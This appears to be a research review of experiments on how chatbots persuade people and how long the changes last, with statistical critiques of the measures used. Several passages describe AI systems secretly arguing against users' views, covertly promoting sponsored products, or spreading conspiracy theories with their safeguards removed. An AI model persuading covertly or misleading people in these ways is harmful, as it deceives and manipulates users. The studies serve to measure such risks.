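Participants in the study of political actions had to do something more personal. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition on issues such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Those who agreed went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and accepted future emails from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only people who finished. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised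 signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither differed significantly from zero.

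The AIs' use of facts seems to explain much of the mismatch. In the first experiment, AIs instructed to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for AIs with randomly chosen instructions, but the two increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies won the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Those strategies included emotional appeals, asking for small commitments first, and helping people plan when and how they would act.

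The two correlations are weak evidence. With only 15 versions to compare, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 around the correlation of 0.05. With eight strategies, the interval around 0.18 is about −0.6 to 0.8. The data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect. And because the correlations compare versions of the AI, they can't show whether the people whose attitudes changed were the ones who signed. The finding about facts is stronger because it appeared in both experiments and the researchers had registered that analysis before the second.

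A further analysis suggests why the effects on attitudes and actions differed. Attitudes moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition at the start, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Political scientists call the first persuasion and the second mobilisation. A supporter who signs after talking with an AI has acted on a view she already held, so her signature isn't evidence that her belief changed. Someone who goes from strong to mild opposition has changed her view but still has no reason to sign.

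Actions can therefore show that a conversation did more than change a survey answer, but they can't show whether a particular belief changed. A better check would test whether people who started out opposed take an action that only someone with the new belief would take.

Votes matter most in politics, but researchers can't watch people cast them. In experiments before national elections in 2024 and 2025, about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed which candidate they said they would vote for after a chatbot argued with them. David Rand, a senior author on the experiments, acknowledged in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that intentions and votes are different. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that the bots made people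 feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own.

### Whether people would have the conversation at all

A survey experiment guarantees that people will see what the AI says. The researchers choose the subject, pay people to take part, and may require them to stay for a minimum time. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for example, people had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. Volunteers may also differ from other people. An expert comment on the election experiments, published by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that participants had chosen to enrol and knew they were talking with a chatbot as part of a study.

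Outside a survey, most people never start a conversation with the AI. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, texts voters messages that can lead to a chat with an AI. One of its partners said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm had sent over 3 million messages this election cycle and held over 35,000 conversations, a little more than one per hundred texts. If every conversation moved a voter by ten points, the average effect would be about 0.12 points per text. The figure per person may be higher, because one voter can receive several texts, or lower, because voters who reply may already agree.

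*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive. Kalla then ran a field experiment with 3,160 people to try to measure what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

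Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Kalla converts these to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. With about a thousand people in each group, an effect as small as 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero.

The two figures are directly comparable only if both groups answered at a similar time after the persuasion. If the third group rated the policy immediately after its conversation, the 0.36 includes a temporary effect from fresh arguments, whereas the secret arguments may have come weeks before the final rating. Fading alone probably would not explain the whole difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of an AI's immediate effect remained a month later. At that rate, 0.36 would shrink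 to about 0.14, still four times the effect of the secret persuasion.

The two versions differ in more than timing. A user who never mentioned the economic policy in the eight weeks received no persuasion, and a user who mentioned it once may have seen a sentence or two. People in the open conversation could also tell what interested the researchers, so their 0.36 may include a demand effect that the secret version largely avoids.

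Secrecy by itself doesn't make persuasion weak. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people browsed a catalogue of real e-books and chose one to keep. A chatbot told to subtly promote sponsored books led more people to choose one than simply placing those books in front of them did. But those conversations were about the choice the chatbot was meant to influence. A fourth group in Kalla's design, in which people had one secretly persuasive conversation about the policy at the researchers' request, would help separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of rarely discussing the subject.

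Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, once campaigns have paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest for a technology that can produce arguments almost for free. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power AIs show in studies does not translate to the real world.

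The American midterm elections of November 2026 seemed to support the sceptics, but they are weak evidence about chatbots. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reported that the AI-generated advertisements and foreign campaigns many people had feared caused no major disruption. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked networks on X drew most of their attention from their own circles. Unlike a chatbot, a video advertisement or a fake account doesn't hold a ten-minute conversation. An election also has no control group, so nobody can say how people would have voted without the advertisements. CNA's experts also warned that some interference may not have come to light.

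Kalla's experiment also supports a more favourable view of the survey research. On this view, survey experiments correctly measure what happens once someone engages, and the mistake is to treat that number as a forecast for a whole population. Kalla's participants used a chatbot in a field experiment, and one open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. That is about nine points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, close to what survey experiments have found. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, but they also point out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics.

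The evidence fits this second view better, but the sceptics may still be right about elections. Forecasting AI's effect on an election means multiplying the effect of a conversation by the share of people who have one, and for political persuasion that share currently looks small. It could grow if people begin to ask chatbots whom to vote for, because the AI would then not have to compete for their attention.

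Repeated use might also change the effect of each conversation. Jones and colleagues note that most experiments use an AI that participants have never used before. People who use one assistant for months might come to trust it more, in which case short experiments would underestimate its influence, or they might learn when to ignore it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only when the researchers told them the correct answers afterwards, which is seldom possible with political opinions.

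Field experiments could settle more of this, but the most informative ones are the hardest to justify because people have to be unaware that an AI is trying to persuade them. In 2025, researchers placed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, without telling the users. The experiment ended after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examined the comments that the forum's moderators later released, and analysed how the AI accounts presented their identities and claimed authority. But the comments can't show what their readers came to believe.

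## How the durability of a change is defined and calculated

A person can sincerely change their mind during a conversation and change it back within a month. Researchers who ask whether an AI's influence lasted may mean any of three outcomes, and each needs its own experiment.

### Persistence, resistance and recovery

Most follow-up studies measure persistence, which is how much of the treatment effect remains after a delay with no further treatment. Researchers ask both groups the same question a week or several months later and calculate the difference between the groups as before.

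Resistance is how well the new belief holds up when someone argues against it. Measuring it takes a second random assignment, in which half of each group later hears the opposing case. Suppose the AI group scores 55 and the control group 47 without the opposing case, and 48 and 44 with it. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4, so half of the effect remains. Looking only at the AI group's seven-point fall would make the change seem more fragile than it was, because the opposing case also lowered the control group's score by three points.

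Recovery is how far people return to their earlier view after they receive a correction or learn that the AI was trying to influence them. Researchers also have to assign the correction or disclosure at random, because the effect would probably shrink with time anyway. If the effect a week later is 6 points among people who heard nothing more and 2 points among people who learned that the chatbot worked for a campaign, the disclosure removed two-thirds of the remaining effect.

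A belief can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Someone may hold a view for a year only because nobody she knows disputes it, then drop it at the first objection. Someone else may defend a view well until he learns who paid for the chatbot. Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them so afterwards. If they do this before the follow-up, the later ratings reflect both how much the change faded over time and how much the disclosure reversed it.

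### The retention ratio

The usual summary of persistence is a simple division:

retention ratio = treatment effect at follow-up ÷ treatment effect right after the exchange

Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, so 1 means that the whole effect remains and 0 means that none does. The comparison is fair only if both effects are measured among the same people. Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment, half of them with the persuading AI, and the immediate effect is 10 points. A month later, 500 of the 1,000 answer again, and the effect among them is 3 points. Dividing 3 by 10 gives a retention of 30 percent. But if the immediate effect among those 500 people was only 6 points, their retention is 3 ÷ 6, or 50 percent.

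The immediate effect on the 500 who did not return must have been about 14 points, because the average was 10. Nobody knows how much of it they kept. If they also kept half, retention in the whole sample is 50 percent. If they lost all of it, retention is 15 percent, and if they lost none, 85 percent. The 30 percent figure is not the retention rate of any group. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this mistake by computing both the immediate and the later effect from the conversations they could follow up.

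The ratio can also fall without anyone in the AI group changing. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that the gap between two groups depends on the movement of both:

change in the gap = change in the AI group − change in the control group

In a hypothetical study, the AI group averages 55 after the conversation and still averages 55 two months later, while favourable news raises the control group from 47 to 52. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 3, a retention of 38 percent. This is correct as a measure of the AI's remaining influence, because the AI group would have reached 52 without the conversation, but it is wrong as a measure of forgetting, because the AI group's average did not fall. Reporting both groups' averages at every date lets readers see whether a gap shrank because the AI group fell back or because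 the control group caught up.

A small first effect makes the ratio nearly useless. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the ratio (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly

(1 ÷ first effect) × √(SE₂² + ratio² × SE₁²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the first and the later effect. Let both be 1 point. An effect that falls from 10 points to 3 then gives a ratio of 30 percent with an interval from about 10 to 50 percent. An effect that falls from 2 points to 0.6 gives the same 30 percent, but the interval runs from about −70 to 130 percent, which covers complete disappearance, full retention and growth. The approximation itself breaks down as the first effect nears zero. Researchers can instead use a bootstrap, which means drawing thousands of new samples from their own participants, recomputing the ratio in each and reporting the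 range.

Many papers report the retention ratio without an interval. In Mahjabin and Baten's (2026) *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 200 people talked with a chatbot designed to make them readier to accept that their beliefs might be wrong, and 200 others had an unrelated chat. On a seven-point scale, the effect was 0.187 points both immediately and two weeks later, and the paper gives a retention ratio of 1.02. But the interval around the difference between the two effects includes a loss of up to 0.09 points, about half of the original effect. The study therefore rules out that the effect disappeared within two weeks, but not that it shrank substantially. Retention also depends on the unit. In standard deviations, the effect fell from 0.46 to 0.41, a retention of 89 percent, presumably because individual changes varied more after two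 weeks.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI kept 14 percent of its effect and human persuaders kept 5 percent, again without intervals. Dividing the ends of each follow-up interval by the immediate effect gives a rough range of 3 to 26 percent for the AI and −15 to 26 percent for the humans. They claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, and the large overlap between the ranges makes even that uncertain.

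### People who do not come back

If the same kinds of people dropped out of both groups in the example of the 1,000 participants, the follow-up comparison would still be fair for those who returned. It stops being fair under differential attrition, when the two groups lose different numbers or kinds of people. If people who resented the AI's arguments ignore the second invitation, those left in the AI group will be more favorable to the policy than those left in the control group, even if nobody's change of view has lasted.

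Equal return rates across groups are reassuring, but they don't rule out bias from dropout. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. In the Trump study, about 58 percent of believers returned for the follow-up in both the chatbot group and the control groups, and the researchers found no significant difference in how those who returned and those who didn't had responded to the chatbot. In the Kirk study, they found signs that returning depended on people's group and on their belief after the conversation.

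One remedy is reweighting, which gives returning participants extra weight to represent similar people who left. Suppose half the 1,000 participants are open-minded, with an immediate effect of 18 points, and half are stubborn, with an effect of 2. The average is 10. If a quarter of the open-minded and three-quarters of the stubborn return, the immediate effect among returners is 6 points, as before. If each type keeps half its effect, the follow-up effect is 9 points for the open-minded and 1 for the stubborn, which averages 3 among the returners. Reweighting counts each open-minded returner four times (1 ÷ 0.25) and each stubborn one 1.33 times (1 ÷ 0.75). This raises the follow-up effect to 5 points, which is the correct 50 percent of the immediate 10.

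In a real study, researchers use earlier ratings and details such as age to estimate each person's chance of returning. Using these estimates to weight the responses in the Kirk study cut the chatbot's later effect on belief in other popular conspiracy theories from 3.3 points to 2.3, and the interval then included zero. The method can correct only for differences researchers recorded. For example, if people who had gone back to their old view were less willing to answer again than equally open-minded people who had not, weighting would not correct for it.

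Lee bounds give a range for the effect and require less knowledge of why people left. Suppose 400 of 500 people return in the AI group and 350 of 500 in the control group, and the effect at follow-up is 3 points. The AI group has 50 extra returners, but nobody can tell which people they are. The researchers first remove the 50 people in the AI group whose ratings moved most toward the AI's position, which gives the lowest plausible effect. They then put those people back and remove the 50 who moved least, which gives the highest. If individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 points, each removal shifts the group's average by about 4.2 points, so the true effect lies between −1.2 and 7.2 points and could be in either direction. The method assumes that talking with the AI made no one less likely to return.

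### The persistence coefficient

Follow-ups are short of statistical power, meaning the ability to detect an effect that exists. The effect has usually shrunk by then, and so has the sample. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, dealt with this by using each person's own movement instead of only the difference between groups. Write r₀ for a person's rating before the conversation, r₁ for the rating just after it and r₂ for the rating at follow-up. The researchers calculate how far each person moved at first (r₁ − r₀) and how far she stands from her starting point later (r₂ − r₀), and then fit

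r₂ − r₀ = b₀ + b₁ × (r₁ − r₀) + b₂ × r₀

The persistence coefficient is b₁. If two people both start at 40, and one stays there while the other rises to 60, a coefficient of 0.3 predicts that the second will be 6 points above the first at follow-up. A coefficient of 1 means that, on average, the whole difference remained, and 0 means that the initial change does not help predict the later rating.

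Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experiments with 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and rate of fading. The coefficient detected an effect in 85 percent of the combinations, compared with 41 percent for the usual comparison of groups at follow-up. In their real data on the 2024 American presidential election, the coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34 more than a month after the conversations, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. The direct comparison of groups implied that 26 percent of the effect remained, but this estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. As a check, the researchers assumed that the 16 percent of participants who did not return had gone all the way back to their first rating, which lowered the coefficient to 0.25.

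The coefficient is not a causal effect, because people were randomly assigned to an AI but how much each person's rating changed was not randomized. Someone might remember a reason of her own for liking a candidate during the conversation, which would raise both her second and third ratings. Lin and colleagues think such confounders are unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Costello and colleagues, who used the same method in the Kirk study, agree but treat the result as only suggestive.

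Their data show that the two approaches can give very different results. A month after the Kirk conversations, the researchers asked about a different event, a shooting at a church in Michigan. The coefficient was statistically significant and implied that 12 percent of people's immediate change had carried over to beliefs about the Michigan shooting. Yet the group that had argued with the chatbot differed from the control groups by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4.

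Random noise in the first two ratings is a further problem. Lin and colleagues simulate noise in the follow-up rating but treat the two earlier ones as exact. A woman whose settled view is 50 might happen to answer 45 the first time. If she answers 50 when asked again minutes later, and 50 after a month, she appears to have moved five points and kept all five, though her view never changed. If noise makes up a tenth of the variation in ratings and is independent each time, the coefficient is about 0.47 in a sample where nobody has changed their mind, even when the formula includes the first rating. The real distortion is probably smaller, because people who answer twice within minutes tend to repeat their first error, but how much smaller is unknown.

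Calculating the coefficient separately in the control group helps a little. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, which they expected because any change of mind should partly last, whatever caused it. But noise would produce the same result. The coefficient also misses "sleeper effects", which appear only after a delay. The treatment effect at follow-up is therefore still the better measure of whether the AI's influence lasted, despite its wide interval, and the coefficient is supporting evidence.

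### The shape of the decay

An effect of 10 points that stands at 3 a month later could have got there in many ways. The table shows three.

| How the effect fades | Right after | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same number of points each day | 10 | 7.7 | 3 | 0 |
| By the same percentage each day (about 4%) | 10 | 6.7 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Quickly at first, then not at all | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

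Someone with ratings only from the first day and day 30 can't distinguish these patterns, which have very different consequences for a vote on day 60. A third measurement on day 10 would separate the last pattern from the other two, but it would hardly separate the first two, because they differ by only one point that day, which is less than the usual margin of error.

More complicated curves need more dates. A curve that drops and then levels off has three unknowns: the size of the drop, its speed and the final level. It can therefore always be made to fit three measurements, and only a fourth could show that it is wrong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that questioned 375 people with a mistaken belief about psychology immediately, after 10 days and after two months. They estimated a separate effect at each date and fitted no curve, which is about as much as three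 dates allow. Their model also included people who had missed one of the later surveys, so it used data from 375 participants rather than only the 311 who answered every time.

Surveying people repeatedly can change their answers. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, an apparent effect after one week in the American sample came from people having seen some of the claims before, which helped every group equally. To avoid this, researchers can give each person only one follow-up survey, randomly assigned to take place after ten days, one month or two months, though this leaves a smaller sample at each date.

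### A recovery rate from October 2026

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, propose a single score for how quickly people return to normal after a manipulative AI reply. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with neutral replies and replies that invoked authority, urgency, popular opinion or moral duty, and measured the effects at once, after 24 hours and after one week. They define their Temporal Recovery Rate as the rate at which behaviour returns toward its baseline, and derive it from a model that epidemiologists use for infections:

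dS/dt = −βSI + μR
dI/dt = βSI − (α + ν)I
dR/dt = αI − μR

S, I and R stand for susceptible, influenced and recovered people. People become influenced at rate β, recover through awareness at rate α, and become susceptible again at rate μ, and ν represents repeated exposure. The paper gives no formula for turning these rates into the recovery score, so another team could not calculate it from new data.

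The equations also fit the experiment poorly. New cases arise in proportion to the number of people already influenced, as with a disease, so if nobody is influenced at the start, nobody ever will be, however manipulative the AI is. The three equations sum to −νI, so people who meet the AI repeatedly drop out of the model altogether. A larger ν therefore shrinks the influenced group faster, whereas Asif and colleagues report that three or more manipulative exchanges slowed recovery by 28 percent.

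| Type of reply | Recovery score | Persistence score after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Popular opinion | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Moral duty | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Neutral | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In every row, the persistence and recovery scores add up to between 1.00 and 1.05, so the recovery score is roughly one minus the persistence score. It describes fading over time, since the researchers did not test a correction or a disclosure. Neutral replies also score 0.32 on persistence, although they contained no manipulation. About half of the 0.61 for authority may therefore be ordinary variation in people's behavior from week to week.

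The sample is too small to support the ranking of tactics. If the recovery score behaved like a simple proportion among 120 people, the interval around 0.42 would run from about 0.33 to 0.51 and would include the score for emotional urgency. Comparing the same people across tactics could narrow the interval, but the paper doesn't report intervals for the scores or how many participants answered after a week. The paper also reports that the type of reply explains 41 percent of the relevant variation in the study's main measure of immediate influence, but the test result implies about 19 percent. The larger gap between manipulative and neutral replies may well be real, but showing that people recover would require a second random assignment, in which some of them learn what the AI had been doing.

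## What follow-ups have found after weeks and months

The first well-known test of durability, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), also produced the result most favourable to AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Researchers have since followed up with participants after delays of two weeks to ten months. On political questions, more than half of the effect was usually gone within a month.

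### Political opinions after one month and after ten

In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), British adults discussed policies with AIs that argued for one side. Researchers asked for their views afterward and again a month later. Among people who talked with GPT-4o and answered both times, 36 percent of the effect remained for the first conversation, which drew on ten policy stances, and 42 percent for the second, which drew on a much wider set. GPT-4o's conversations had moved people 2.9 points, or 41 percent, further than a 200-word written message, which implies an immediate effect of about 10 points. Roughly 4 points were left after a month.

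Lin and colleagues found that a similar share of the effect lasted in their experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, published in Nature. The AI argued for Kamala Harris with some participants and for Donald Trump with others, and participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. After more than a month, an estimated quarter to a third of the effect remained, depending on the method. Participants presumably heard a great deal from both campaigns between the two surveys, which may have made the effect fade faster than it would have on a less publicized subject.

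The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone whom an AI, a layperson, a debater or a canvasser had tried to persuade, along with the control group. In the experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69 percent of the original participants, rated the same policies again. The median delay was ten months overall and five months for the experiment with canvassers. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14 percent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), or 5 percent.

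After ten months the AI was still ahead of the humans, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). This doesn't show that its arguments lasted any better, since its effect may have been easier to detect by then only because it started larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had some reason to expect it. The AI's long messages arrived almost instantly and may have left people little time to think of objections, and older research suggests that attitudes adopted without much scrutiny tend to be short-lived. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the statistical models registered for the original experiments, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable method.

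Unless the two studies differ in some way that matters, the one-month and ten-month results indicate that most of the change disappears early and a small remainder fades slowly or not at all. After one month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. An effect of 12.9 points that kept shrinking at that rate would be less than a hundredth of a point after ten months, but the actual figure was 1.9 points. The studies are reasonably comparable because both used British participants from the same recruitment platform and asked similar questions about policy, but only repeated surveys of one sample could confirm the pattern.

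In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to the same charity. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI group gave 1.4 percentage points more than the canvassers' group (−2.2 to 5.0), down from a 14.7-point lead the first time. The top of that interval is about a third of the original lead.

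The charity still has the first donation, though. When someone acts once and can't easily undo it, the influence only has to last until she acts. If a political campaign's arguments fade within a month, it loses little with voters it reached the night before the election, but most of what it gained with voters it reached months earlier.

### Effects that seem not to fade

Two experiments with a two-week follow-up found no fading. One is Mahjabin and Baten's study of intellectual humility, where the effect was the same size at both times. About 346 of the 400 participants answered the second time. Right after the conversation, 14.5 percent of the treatment group had improved by more than the researchers would expect from measurement error, compared with 4.5 percent of the control group. The chatbot taught people what intellectual humility is, asked them questions about their own reasoning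 and had them invent situations in which humility would help, rather than arguing for a position. The effects of this kind of practice may last longer than those of a list of arguments. But the study relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and someone who has just completed a lesson on a virtue has a reason to claim more of it, perhaps even two weeks later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an effect that grew over time. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Each person then discussed four acts with a persuading chatbot and four with a neutral one. The persuading chatbot argued for a more lenient view of acts the person had rated above 5 and a stricter view of acts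 rated below 5. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

For acts that people had first judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. In standard deviations, the fall grew from 0.83 to 1.05. But ratings of the acts people had discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, by 0.03 points at first and by a total of 0.20 after two weeks. Subtracting those declines leaves a fall of 0.47 points on both dates, so the effect held steady. Ratings changed more where the chatbot had argued for strictness, rising from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, but only 26 people contributed to those averages, and the last two did not differ significantly.

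Regression to the mean could also produce much of this pattern, because the persuading chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they mixed acts with high and low first ratings, so upward and downward movements toward the middle would cancel out. Regression would also look durable, because chance error in the first rating affects every later comparison. It might even appear to grow if people remember and repeat their first rating a few minutes later but have forgotten it after two weeks. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses excluded regression to the mean. The most direct check would be to score the neutral acts by their movement toward the middle, as the researchers did for the others.

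The effect was also narrow. The chatbot had a small overall influence on participants' ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, but this influence had disappeared after two weeks.

A third favourable result, from the University of Waterloo thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), covers a much longer period. People discussed legal kidney markets and free trade with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which used utilitarian arguments about overall benefit, deontological arguments about duties and rights, emotional appeals, or stories. All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks only the stories still had an effect, but the change pooled across all four kinds was still present after eighteen weeks.

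These findings conflict less than they appear to, because dividing participants among four kinds of argument leaves each group small. In small groups, an effect can persist and still fail a significance test, and the stories may have passed partly by luck. The thesis also found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. A memorable conversation might help a change of mind last, or people who were impressed enough to change their minds might remember the conversation better.

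### Carry-over to later events

If an AI persuades someone that one conspiracy theory is wrong, they may become more sceptical of the next one. Costello and colleagues tested this after their experiments on conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of Charlie Kirk. In the follow-ups, they asked people about other events and theories, so the results can't show whether people still doubted the original theory.

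Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. Within days, the researchers opened a survey about it to a pool that included the earlier participants. Of the 462 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt, 270 answered. Those who had argued with the chatbot were less likely than the control group to think that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84) or that the truth would stay hidden from most people (0.48, 0.29 to 0.78). If half of the control group held the first belief, an odds ratio of 0.52 would mean that about 34 percent of the chatbot group did. Weighting the answers to account for people who didn't return barely changed either result.

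The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, with 872 of 1,042 believers returning, and the researchers had preregistered it. It found much less. There was no detectable effect on beliefs about the Michigan church shooting, and the effect on other popular conspiracy theories did not hold up after weighting.

The second Trump incident had the same target as the first and raised much the same questions about his protection, so people could reuse what the chatbot had told them. The church shooting had little to do with Kirk. It also attracted less suspicion, with an average conspiracy rating of 48 out of 100 compared with 63 for the Kirk killing, so there was less suspicion to reduce. The Trump result may also have been partly luck. The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight because it had three times as many returning participants and a registered analysis.

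### Whether a correction reverses the change

A correction may immediately reverse an effect that would otherwise fade slowly. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, then told participants that it had misled them and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, the misleading AI raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second experiment, which used an ordinary version of GPT-4o instead of one with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below the start. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft began at 49, reached 99 after the first conversation and ended at 10.

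Every misled participant received the correction, so there was no uncorrected group for comparison. The drop of 15 to 19 points came within minutes, too quickly to be ordinary fading. Part of it could be a demand effect, because the researchers had just told people that the AI had deceived them. The correction combined disclosure with rebuttal, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

The final ratings may also understate how much of the misleading AI's influence remained after the correction. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, 6.3 points lower than people who were misled and then corrected. In the second experiment, the gap was 9.7 points. These gaps don't measure the remaining influence precisely, because the correction was a different conversation from the one-sided case against the theory.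 But they suggest that the correction didn't lower belief as much as an honest conversation would have.

Belief might also rise again after the correction. Researchers would need another survey weeks later to find out, and comparing corrected with uncorrected people would mean leaving some deceived until then, which would be hard to justify. People outside an experiment would also be unlikely to get such a good correction. In this one, a chatbot corrected participants immediately and addressed the particular false claims they had just read.

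### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Delay | Returned | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | AI rebutting a conspiracy theory, against an unrelated chat | 2 months | – | Treatment effect | Undiminished |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | GPT-4o arguing about UK policy, against no persuasion | 1 month | – | Effect among people who answered twice | 36% and 42% retained |
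| Lin and colleagues | Pro-Harris AI against pro-Trump AI | Over 1 month | 84% | Persistence coefficient; group comparison | 34%; 26% (may be zero) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes | AI or human persuaders, against a neutral chat | Median 10 months | 69% | Effect in the conversations followed up | AI 14%, humans 5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | AI or canvassers, against a neutral chat | 4.5 months | – | Effect on a new donation | Not detectable |
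| Costello and colleagues, Trump | AI rebuttal, against a fact sheet or unrelated chat | 2 months | 58% | Beliefs about a similar event | Odds roughly halved |
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | As above | 1 month | 84% | Beliefs about an unrelated event | Not detectable |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Lesson in humility, against an unrelated chat | 2 weeks | 87% | Treatment effect | All retained |
| Teng and colleagues | Persuading and neutral chats, same 53 people | 2 weeks | 89% | Change in each person's ratings | All retained |
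| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | Four kinds of argument | 18 weeks | – | Change in attitude | Still present overall |

Effects lasted in full in the two-week studies and had mostly faded in the ten-month study, so the time before follow-up partly explains why results differ. It can't explain why belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months while more than half of the change in policy opinions disappeared within one month.

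The subject matter may explain this. A conspiracy theory often rests on particular factual claims, and someone who learns why a claim is wrong has little reason to return to it. Support for a policy depends on weighing reasons for and against, and an AI that gives three dozen reasons for one side doesn't remove the reasons for the other. People also keep hearing both sides of political questions in the news and from friends.

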